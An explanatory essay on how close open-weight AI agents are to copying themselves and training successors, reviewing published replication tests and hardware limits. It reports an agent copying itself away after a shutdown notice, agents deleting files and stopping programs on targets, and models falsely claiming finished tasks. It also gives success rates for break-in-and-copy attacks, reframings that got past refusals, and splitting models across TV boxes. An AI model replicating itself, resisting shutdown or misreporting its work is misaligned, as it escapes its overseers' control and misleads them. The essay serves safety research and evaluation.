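# Open-weight AI models that copy themselves and train successors: how near the capability is and what selection would do

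## What it takes for a language model to copy itself

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and are set during training. Some companies keep the file of weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other programs send the model text and receive its answers. Others publish the file, so anyone can download, run, copy and alter the model. Models published this way are usually called open-weight models.

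An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out commands. It can operate a computer much as a person does, including copying files and installing programs. An agent that runs on an open-weight model might therefore install the same model on another machine, where the copy might do the same. The agent might also train a changed version of itself. How far this could go without a large data centre, and what natural selection would do to the copies if they began to multiply, depend on what an agent would have to copy and what counts as a copy.

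### The parts of an agent

A running agent has four parts. The weights are by far the largest. Inference software loads the weights into memory and uses them to generate text. A harness runs commands, keeps notes and calls tools on the model's behalf. The fourth part is text, which includes the instructions that give the agent its goal and the notes it has accumulated.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the parts work together. The harness, which the paper calls a scaffolding program, sends the model a text that states the goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness finds the command in the model's text, runs it, and adds the command and its result to the text it sends the model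 next, and the cycle repeats. The model only writes text, and it affects the computer only because the harness treats some of that text as commands.

A model's weights take up far more space than the text files that distinguish one agent from another. The online essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (Eggsyntax, 2026) puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte, at two bytes per parameter. The text files for an agent on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, come to about 50 kilobytes, so the weights are about twenty million times larger.

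Copying need not depend on self-knowledge, which a language model in a sense lacks. Its weights are used to calculate every word, but they never appear in the text it receives, so it cannot read them there. Nor could it output them all at once, because a neural network has far more weights than outputs. A layer that turns A numbers into B numbers typically needs A × B weights. In *Neural Network Quine* (2018), Chang and Lipson trained a small network of 20,100 weights to report them one at a time. Given a position, the network returned its estimate of the weight stored there. Training reduced the average error only from 0.067 to 0.040, and a model of 500 billion weights is about 25 million times larger. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) adds the objection that even a successful network of this type would depend on outside machinery, which it does not produce, for its training and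 replication.

An agent with access to a file system can avoid these problems. As Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), it can simply copy the file that holds its weights and start a new instance. This doesn't require interpreting the weights, and it produces an exact copy, which introspection could not.

The agent does need access to the file containing its weights, which is easier to get when the weights are open. An agent that works through a company's API would have to break into the company's servers to copy its weights, and in the meantime the company can refuse its requests, slow them down or close the account. An agent running on an open-weight model may already have the file on its own machine, and if not, it can download a copy. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), some agents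 downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine, although nobody had suggested it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a self-spreading program they built that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, and they note that a provider's refusals and rate limits don't affect it.

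Publication is also irreversible. A company can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it without permission. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, can add skills to a model or stop it from refusing certain requests.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. The difficulty seemed to be logical. A machine needs a complete description of whatever it builds. If it is building a copy of itself, and the description is part of the machine, then the description must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

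Von Neumann's answer, first in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) and then at more length in the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), was a division of labour. Imagine a machine afloat among a large supply of parts. Unit A builds whatever a description tells it to build. Unit B copies descriptions without acting on them. Unit C is a control that sets A and B going in turn. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, and start with

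(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

C first has B copy the description. C then has A follow one copy to build a new A + B + C from the floating parts. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring is again (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), so it can repeat the process. The 1948 version builds before it copies, but the result is the same. A interprets the description, while B copies it without interpreting it, so the description never has to describe itself and the regress does not start. Von Neumann pointed out that none of the three units can reproduce on its own.

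A language-model agent fits this pattern quite well. The description is the set of files containing the weights, the harness and the instructions. A copy command acts as B. Starting the inference software on the new machine acts as A, since it turns an inert file into a running model, and the running agent is C. Copying is in one respect easier for the agent than for von Neumann's machine. He thought a machine would be hard to copy directly, because its parts connect in all directions, but that a description laid out as a chain would be easy to copy, and a model file is already laid out that way.

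The scheme also allows for inherited changes. It can include a unit D that plays no part in reproduction but is in the description. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile, but a change to the description of D produces offspring that have an altered D and pass it on.

### Four meanings of "copying itself"

People use the word "self-replication" for at least four achievements, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

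The simplest form of self-copying is copying the weights to another disk without running them. To install a working replica, the model must also put the inference software, harness and instructions on the new machine and get the copy running. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the copied model answered requests. They judged separately whether the replica could go on to produce another replica on yet another machine, which is self-replication in the strict sense, and they observed this in tests.

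Training a changed successor is a separate capability from spreading to new machines. An agent could train a successor on the machine it already occupies without ever spreading, and a line of exact copies could spread for years without training anything.

When a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, they have copied a file, and if they add a harness and some instructions, they have made a new working replica. The model did nothing to bring this about. Hintze would point out that everything that reproduces depends on something else: viruses use a host cell's machinery, and humans need a mate and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. That is right, so no law of nature rules out counting copying with human help as self-copying. The distinction is still useful, because copying that needs a person's decision each time stops when people decide to stop.

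Computer viruses can pass the strict test, making copies of copies with nobody helping, without any intelligence. So can worms, which Guan and colleagues define as malware that replicates itself from machine to machine across a network. Self-replication alone is therefore no sign of an advanced system. Conventional malware runs fixed code that exploits weaknesses its author knew about. A language model can work out how to attack a machine that nobody described to it in advance, but its file is vastly larger than a virus. The program that Guan and colleagues built combines a worm with a language model. In that case, it seems most natural to say that the worm reproduces and the language model is one of its parts.

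The hardest of the three cases comes from Air and colleagues, who tested Claude and GPT models alongside open-weight ones. Claude and GPT models run behind an API and cannot transfer their own weights, so they had to install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they succeeded, the weights had been transferred and a working model was running on a new machine. This was not self-replication, despite what the paper's title suggests, because the model that did the installing had different weights from the one it installed. Any further copies would be copies of Qwen, and making them would depend on Qwen's abilities. Air and colleagues still had a sensible reason for the test, which was to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up with the best closed ones.

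An agent that downloads its weights from a public site ends up with the same bytes as if it had copied its own, so the result is a replica. But von Neumann warned that researchers can define away the problem of self-reproduction by choosing elementary parts that are too large. If whole organisms are available ready-made, little remains to explain. A published model is a very large part, but the agent still has to find a machine with suitable hardware, gain the use of it and get everything to run there, and attempts can fail at any of these steps.

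An agent can also copy only its text files and send its requests to a model on a company's server. Eggsyntax calls such an agent a personality self-replicator. It needs few resources to spread, but it stops working if every available provider blocks it. It is not a replica in the sense of a working copy of a model.

### What natural selection requires

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and there is inheritance, meaning that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. In a 1985 version, Lewontin called his three conditions necessary and sufficient. The textbook chapter *Evolution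 and Natural Selection* interprets that version as a conditional statement about what follows if a species meets the conditions, not a report that any actual species does. The conditions don't refer to cells or genes, so they can apply to software too.

Exact copying meets only some of the conditions for natural selection. Suppose that a hundred identical replicas run on a hundred machines, and that administrators find and delete half. Only the survivors go on to make copies, so the replicas differ in reproduction, and their copies inherit everything. But the survivors escaped by luck, so their offspring will be no better at avoiding deletion than those of the deleted replicas would have been. The population can grow or shrink but cannot adapt. Hintze concludes that a copied weight file replicates but does not evolve. Von Neumann met a similar difficulty with growing crystals, which are self-reproducing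 by any naive definition, though nobody wants to call them that. He suggested making the capacity for heritable mutation part of the definition of self-reproduction.

A population descended from two different models contains heritable variation from the start, even if every copy is exact, and the model that spreads faster will crowd out the other. This selection can favor one founder over the other but cannot produce a new model. An agent that copies its weights exactly may still pass on altered instructions and longer notes in its text files. According to Eggsyntax, a mutation can be as simple as an agent adding a line to such a file. Hintze's conclusion therefore holds for the weights but not necessarily for the whole agent.

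### Being able to and trying to

Much of the present concern goes back to 2023, when Kinniment and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this capability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and notice that a strategy is failing and change to another. The third item groups installing a replica with training a successor.

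Kinniment and colleagues left stealing the weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if a model's weights had already leaked. An open-weight model is in that position from the day of its release. The agents of 2023 were far from this threshold, but it mattered to Kinniment and colleagues because once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone trying to put a limit on the harm it could do has to account for thousands or millions of copies running for years.

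Later papers define the concept differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) singles out self-replication as an essential step and tests it from end to end. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025), divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on new computers and persisting there. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

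This section concerns capability, which is what a system can do if it tries, and not propensity, which is whether it does try. Researchers have to work to keep propensity out of their measurements. The models that Kinniment and colleagues tested often refused parts of the work, because their makers had trained them to turn down unethical requests. A human overseer would then replace a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one that announced a plan, and let the model continue. Air and colleagues excluded refusals from their success rates, which removed 77 of one model's 124 runs. The agents in the remaining runs were following a prompt that told them to replicate, so a high success rate in such a test does not show whether a model would copy itself unasked.

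A low propensity to self-copy is less of a safeguard in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because anyone who has the weights can instruct the model to copy itself and fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

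## Tests of whether models can copy themselves

In a 2024 test, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded in nine of ten trials at starting a second copy of itself on a machine it already occupied. In a test published in 2026, GPT-5, a much stronger model, failed in all 47 attempts to break into a server and install another company's model there. The results are compatible because the tasks were very different. Interpreting any such result requires knowing what the agent had at the start and what counted as success.

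### Copying with access provided

The least demanding test, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), gave eight models five routine computer tasks, such as duplicating a program file, leaving a process running in the background, and copying a file into a neighbouring container (a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer). The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Conventional viruses can do most of what SOCK measures. None of the tasks involved weights, and the default disk limit of one gigabyte would have been far too small for the weights of the models tested. The overall score also rewards speed and efficiency, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last.

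In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai required an agent to copy all of itself. They put its weights, harness and start-up programs in one folder. The machine had eight GPUs, enough to run two complete agents at once. They told the agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end, with the same functions as the original and no dependence on it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five.

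In three of Llama's trials, the agent lacked the knowledge needed to replicate. Sometimes it did not account for a replica needing its own running model, so it kept sending messages to a copy that could not answer, or started a dummy server in the model's place. In another failed trial, an agent identified its own inference server as a possible obstacle to the new one and shut it down, which ended its own run. The team also told agents to have their replicas replicate in turn. They saw this work with both models but give no success rate.

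With only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 60% to 98% for Qwen and from 24% to 76% for Llama. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, also objects that the task was rather trivial. The agent copied and started files in about thirty steps, all of a kind that language models do well. It did not earn money or buy computing power, as METR's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation requires. These objections seem right. The result was surprising because OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger models failed even on parts of the process. The Fudan team probably succeeded because they set an easier task and used a more helpful harness, which had the model list what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each command.

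The team's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models and moved the copy to a separate container with its own GPU. The agent had to install itself, whereas earlier tests by METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had asked agents to install a small open-weight model other than the one they were running on. The agent received a login name and password for a service that would open the new container. The container had only basic software, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list that came with the agent's files. The agent had to log in, transfer its files, work out what was missing, and start both the inference server and the harness with the right settings. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A tester then sent the replica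 a greeting to check that it answered.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen2.5-32B did best, with seven successes each. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Success was correlated (r = 0.69) with a model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. The count of 11 could be too low, because a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials.

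In some further trials, all with Qwen2.5-72B, the agent faced obstacles on the target machine. It installed missing tools, stopped programs that were in its way, and deleted files to make room for itself. In another trial, it read a notice that a new version would replace it and that its own version would be permanently shut down. Its instructions were to analyse the notice and try to maintain the system's persistent operation, and it copied itself to another machine. The team calls this self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. The instructions didn't explicitly tell the agent to copy itself, but copying is a direct way to keep a system running, so the trial is weak evidence about what a model would do unasked.

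### Testing the parts separately

The Fudan agents were provided with a machine. Outside a test, an agent would also have to find or pay for one, and then keep it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* covers these stages but tests each one separately. It has 65 tasks in 20 families. In one family the agent signs up for a cloud computing account, in another it tries to fool an identity check with a fabricated photograph, and in a third it has to get weights past security measures of varying strength. Each task gives the agent the starting position it needs, often with a simulated version of the outside service. An agent can therefore succeed at a task even if it couldn't have reached that starting position itself.

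None of the seven models tested in 2025 could do all the tasks. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If replication took four such steps and the agent had one attempt at each, it would get through all of them about once in 50,000 tries. Retrying would help a great deal, but only at steps where a failure does not get the agent noticed or shut out.

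The Institute designed the benchmark mainly to support negative conclusions. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate on the open internet, but one that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together. The negative conclusion is weaker for open-weight models. All seven models tested failed the identity check completely and struggled to get weights past realistic defences. An open-weight model doesn't have to get past those defences because its weights are already public, and an agent that takes over machines without paying for them can avoid the identity check. An open-weight model still has to install itself and keep running, however, and the seven models did poorly at that too. One of the harder task families, recursive replication, tests whether an agent can deploy a copy on a network of machines and whether that copy can do the same.

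Some failures had little to do with ability. Models reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action, and some identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. Scores have risen quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts across 11 of the 20 task families, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Those two were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and persisting, and the tasks were simplified versions of real ones.

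In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Because the two pointed in opposite directions, the overall verdict under the paper's grading rules was "speculative". The disagreement is mostly about what "replication" covers. The Fudan team showed that some models could install themselves on a machine once they had the login, and the RepliBench researchers showed that models had trouble with some of the other stages. Both findings can be true, and Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their verdict does not cover the first test that combined breaking into a machine with copying.

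### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published that test in May 2026 after more than a thousand runs. Each run used two containers joined by an isolated network. The agent ran in one, and the other held a web application with a security weakness. The agent had to gain full control of the second container, put the weights and harness on it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the replica answered requests.

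The prompt gave the target's name and address and listed the main steps, but the agent had to find the weakness on its own. The agent had standard command-line tools and could run any command without asking permission. For the open-weight models, the prompt split the work between two agents so that neither would run out of context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The first agent broke in and then launched the second to do the copying. Claude and GPT models did the whole job in a single session.

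The targets were deliberately easy. Each application had one common, simple weakness that gave access to the login details for the whole machine. Real web applications rarely expose those details, so a real intruder would usually need further steps. The targets also had no firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Air and colleagues regard the copying that follows a break-in as their main contribution, and the experiment is much better evidence about copying than about hacking.

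The table below gives the results for the standard target. The success rate leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights installed | Total runs | Refusals | Attempts | Working replicas | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
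| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The highest figure, 81% for Opus 4.6, is for installing Qwen's weights, as the Claude and GPT models were not copying their own. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest rate of copying itself, at 33%. It is also one of the smallest models in the table and ran on a single data-centre GPU. It may not be better at this than Qwen3.5-122B, which had a rate of 19%. With samples of 48 and 47, that gap could easily arise by chance, and the two models used different harnesses. Air and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4,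 but GPT-5.4 had to move a larger set of weights and used a different harness, so the tie is weak evidence about which model is more able.

Leaving out refusals changes some of the success rates a lot. Across all runs, including refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7%, GPT-5.4 in 15%, Qwen3.6-27B in 27% and Opus 4.6 in 72%. Refusals also depended heavily on how the task was worded. The Qwen models often objected that the access was unauthorised, and the researchers could get past this by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. In later runs against other targets, Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 runs in one series and 327 of 421 in the next. Air and colleagues think the name of the new target, which appeared in the prompt, set off the extra refusals.

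### Where the attempts failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. For Qwen3.6-27B, the 48 attempts break down as follows. All 48 found the web application, and 28 gained full control of the target. Of those 28, 27 launched the second agent, and all 27 second agents found the weights and got them onto the target. Only 16 then managed to start the inference server, and all 16 of those replicas answered requests. The stages multiply to give the overall rate:

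28/48 × 27/28 × 16/27 = 16/48 ≈ 33%.

Nearly all the failures came at two steps. Twenty attempts failed to break in, and eleven copied the model but failed to start it. Eliminating either kind of failure would have raised the success rate to about the same level. The rate would have been 56% (27/48) if every copied model had started, and 57% (16/28) if every attempt had broken in and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate as before.

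Qwen3.5-122B's main problem was handing the job over to a second agent, which Qwen3.6-27B almost always managed. The 122B model gained control of the target in 30 of 47 attempts, but started a second agent in only 15 of those. Twelve of the second agents found the weights, nine copied them, and all nine got the model running. According to Air and colleagues, failures after the handover usually came from running out of context or from slow file transfers rather than from limits on the models' abilities. A better harness might prevent many of these failures. The team did not tailor the harness or prompts to any open-weight model or fine-tune any model for the task, so someone determined could probably get better results.

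The Claude models show the importance of installation most clearly. Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced 2 working replicas. Opus 4.5, from November, also broke in every time. It transferred the weights in 32 of 37 attempts and started the server in 26, but only 6 replicas answered. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, broke in and transferred the weights in 35 of 36 attempts and produced 29 working replicas. Like Opus 4, GPT-5 usually failed after breaking in. It took control of the target in 45 of 47 attempts and transferred the weights in 20, but never got the server to start.

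In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside commentator, Casanova-Mazet, called the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months the genuinely new part of the work. The rise came from models getting better at moving very large files and making inference software run on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. The older Claude models already broke into these targets every time, so the test could not show whether the newer ones were better at breaking in. Against well-defended servers, breaking in might be the harder step, and most attempts might fail before the model could install anything.

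### Copies that make copies

To test whether replicas could produce further replicas, Air and colleagues saved a machine exactly as Qwen3.5-122B had left it after copying itself there, then started runs from it against a new target. They repeated this with a third target. The success rate, again excluding refusals, was 19% at the first hop (9 of 47), 9% at the second (10 of 114) and 6% at the third (6 of 94).

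The decline came from the installation step. Of the agents that gained full control of the target, 30% produced a working replica at the first hop, 9% at the second and 7% at the third. Break-ins became more successful, with agents gaining full control in 64% of attempts at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third. The model was the same at every hop, so it had not lost any ability through copying. One possible cause is that the later attempts started from a machine set up by an earlier agent instead of the researchers. Each replica had its own arrangement of folders, scripts and settings, which could make the next copy harder. But the targets also changed from hop to hop, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

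Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.1% chance that a line of copies would get through all three hops with one attempt at each. A replica that fails can often try again, so this is not an estimate of how long a real line would last. The researchers also restarted the agent themselves at each hop. In a variant where the copying agent had to launch the next attacker on the new machine, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B reached a working replica.

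One demonstration used four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the replica. That replica did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next replica did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different security weakness. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last replica still working.

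This chain shows that an open-weight model can replicate in the strict sense, at least under favourable conditions, but it is a single success and does not come with a success rate. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded one time in three at every hop, as it did on the standard target, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 tries. The researchers also configured each machine so that the same target name led to the next one, which let an unchanged prompt work at every hop and meant that no replica had to search for a victim.

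Every target also had suitable hardware. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end GPUs, and even the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-centre GPU that few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding a server with such hardware that a current open-weight model can reach and break into, but they did not test this. No one tried to stop the agents, either. Moving that much data and starting a new model on a GPU leaves traces that a defender could notice, although large transfers and inference servers are also normal when running AI systems.

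Two later experiments in 2026 removed some of these restrictions. In June, Guan and colleagues reported that their worm, running on a model that fits on one GPU, had found weaknesses, gained control and launched independent replicas across an isolated network of varied machines. In October, Anthropic tested whether models could spread without data-centre hardware. According to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, but Anthropic had left the way into each device unprotected and calls the result an upper bound.

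## The hardware a copy needs

The targets in the Palisade tests had data-centre GPUs, but a replica doesn't strictly need one. A language model can run on almost any computer with room for its weights, and there are ways around that limit, but it may run too slowly to be useful as an agent. The number of machines that could host a replica therefore depends on how large a model has to be to spread, and how slowly it can run and still do so.

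### Memory

The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers commonly publish weights at two bytes (16 bits) each, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. A typical method divides the weights into small groups, records one scale for each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. At 4 bits, which allow 16 values, the same model needs 13.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scales.

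| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

The Qwen3.5-122B file in the Palisade tests was 119 gigabytes, close to the 8-bit size. A cheap TV box may have 4 gigabytes of memory, an ordinary laptop 16, and a top gaming graphics card 24 or 32. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on the graphics card, barely fits on the laptop, and does not fit on the TV box. The largest models need far more memory than any of these devices has. Mistral Large 4 needs an eight-GPU server with over a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

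A running model also needs memory for data other than its weights. It saves some intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, these results take up about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A context of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 4.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights need at 4 bits. Agents use more of this memory as they work, because the commands they run and the output of those commands are added to the context.

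Rounding the weights also makes a model worse. The loss is usually small at 8 bits and modest at 4, and it grows quickly below that. Even a modest loss can hurt an agent, because errors compound. If a job takes fifty steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish the job in 61% of attempts. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. A model that rounds its own weights to fit a smaller machine also produces an inexact copy of itself.

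At the small end, Saxton installed Gemma 3 1B on a home-automation computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The 4-bit file was 768 megabytes, more than the formula gives, probably because such files keep some weights at higher precision. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model this small fits on almost any computer, but it is far from able to set up software on an unfamiliar machine.

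### Speed, disk and network

To produce one token, a computer has to read all the weights that the model uses for that token. The speed of its memory therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model can produce at most about 4 tokens a second on an ordinary PC whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, and about 74 on a gaming graphics card whose memory delivers 1,000.

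Mixture-of-experts models raise this ceiling. Most of their weights are divided among many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few experts for each token. The "A4B" in the name Gemma4-26B-A4B means that only about 4 billion of the 26 billion parameters are active at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the PC would read about 2 gigabytes per token instead of 13, and the ceiling would rise to about 25 tokens a second. But the model still needs space for all 26 billion parameters, since the next token may use different experts, and it is generally less able than an ordinary model of the same total size.

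Most experts in a mixture-of-experts model are idle at any moment, so they can stay on disk until the router picks them. *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop* (Stevens, 2026) describes running a model with 150 billion parameters this way on a laptop with no usable GPU. The drive spent under eleven seconds delivering data while the model generated 200 tokens, so a faster drive could have saved at most about a twentieth of a second per token. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Colibrì project ran a 1.5-terabyte model, slowly, with only 25 gigabytes of memory. Both results show that a model can run with less memory than the table suggests. But the whole file still has to be on the disk, and few household devices have 1.5 terabytes free.

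Transferring the file to another machine also takes time. A 13.5-gigabyte file takes an hour and a half over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, and a 1.5-terabyte file takes a week. The smaller file takes under two minutes between servers on a gigabit link.

Large transfers are also easy to notice. Security experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade study objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good objection to a replicator built on a very large model, but a weaker one if a quantised file of 5 or 15 gigabytes is enough. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that an internet provider might still notice household devices sending large files to devices they do not normally communicate with. A replicator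 that downloaded its weights from a public site would avoid that signal, because a TV box that receives several gigabytes in an evening looks much like one that is playing a film.

### A model on fifteen TV boxes

A model that is too big for one machine can be split across several. A language model consists of layers that run in a fixed order, so each machine can hold a few layers, run them, and pass the result to the next machine. Splitting the model this way does not make its answers worse, but each token has to pass through every machine before the model can start on the next token.

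Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, ran Gemma4-26B-A4B on fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55, for a total of $825. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the boxes were on the same local network and each handled two layers. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second.

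That is one token every 2.6 seconds. Suppose that an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and commands before each action. One step would take

2,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 5,100 seconds, or about 85 minutes,

and the agent could take about 17 steps a day. The agents in the first Fudan study needed about thirty steps to copy themselves on a machine they already occupied. At this speed, thirty such steps would take 43 hours, not counting the time to read the output of each command. An agent that wrote less before acting would be faster, though small models often need the reasoning to get a step right. The estimate fits with the study's own expectation, which Stanciuc reports, that each copy would take a day or more.

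An attacker's boxes would also be less convenient than Anthropic's. Few homes have fifteen boxes, so the chain would have to run between households. If each of the fifteen hops added 50 milliseconds, a token would take about 0.75 seconds longer, which is only a nuisance. Reliability is a bigger problem. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are available at once only 46% of the time. Spare boxes holding the same layers would solve this, but each model would then need more boxes.

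According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers divided Gemma among the boxes by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the hardware can run a fairly capable model very slowly, but not that an agent could organise fifteen TV boxes belonging to strangers into a working computer.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar devices

A separate experiment tested whether a small model could do the installation. Qwen3.5-9B had to get Llama 3.1 8B running on nine types of hardware, including a small Nvidia circuit board, a Mac and a PC with a gaming graphics card, and it succeeded on eight. This is perhaps the most informative result in the study, because many of the Palisade attempts failed at installation and because ordinary malware cannot adapt to a device its author did not plan for.

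However, "eight of nine" counts types of hardware, not attempts. In a related test of setting up a model, the same Qwen model succeeded in only 45% of attempts at first, although the rate rose when it could read notes left by earlier runs. Anthropic also let it consult Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. According to 华尔街见闻, this did not help because the small model could not form useful questions when it got stuck.

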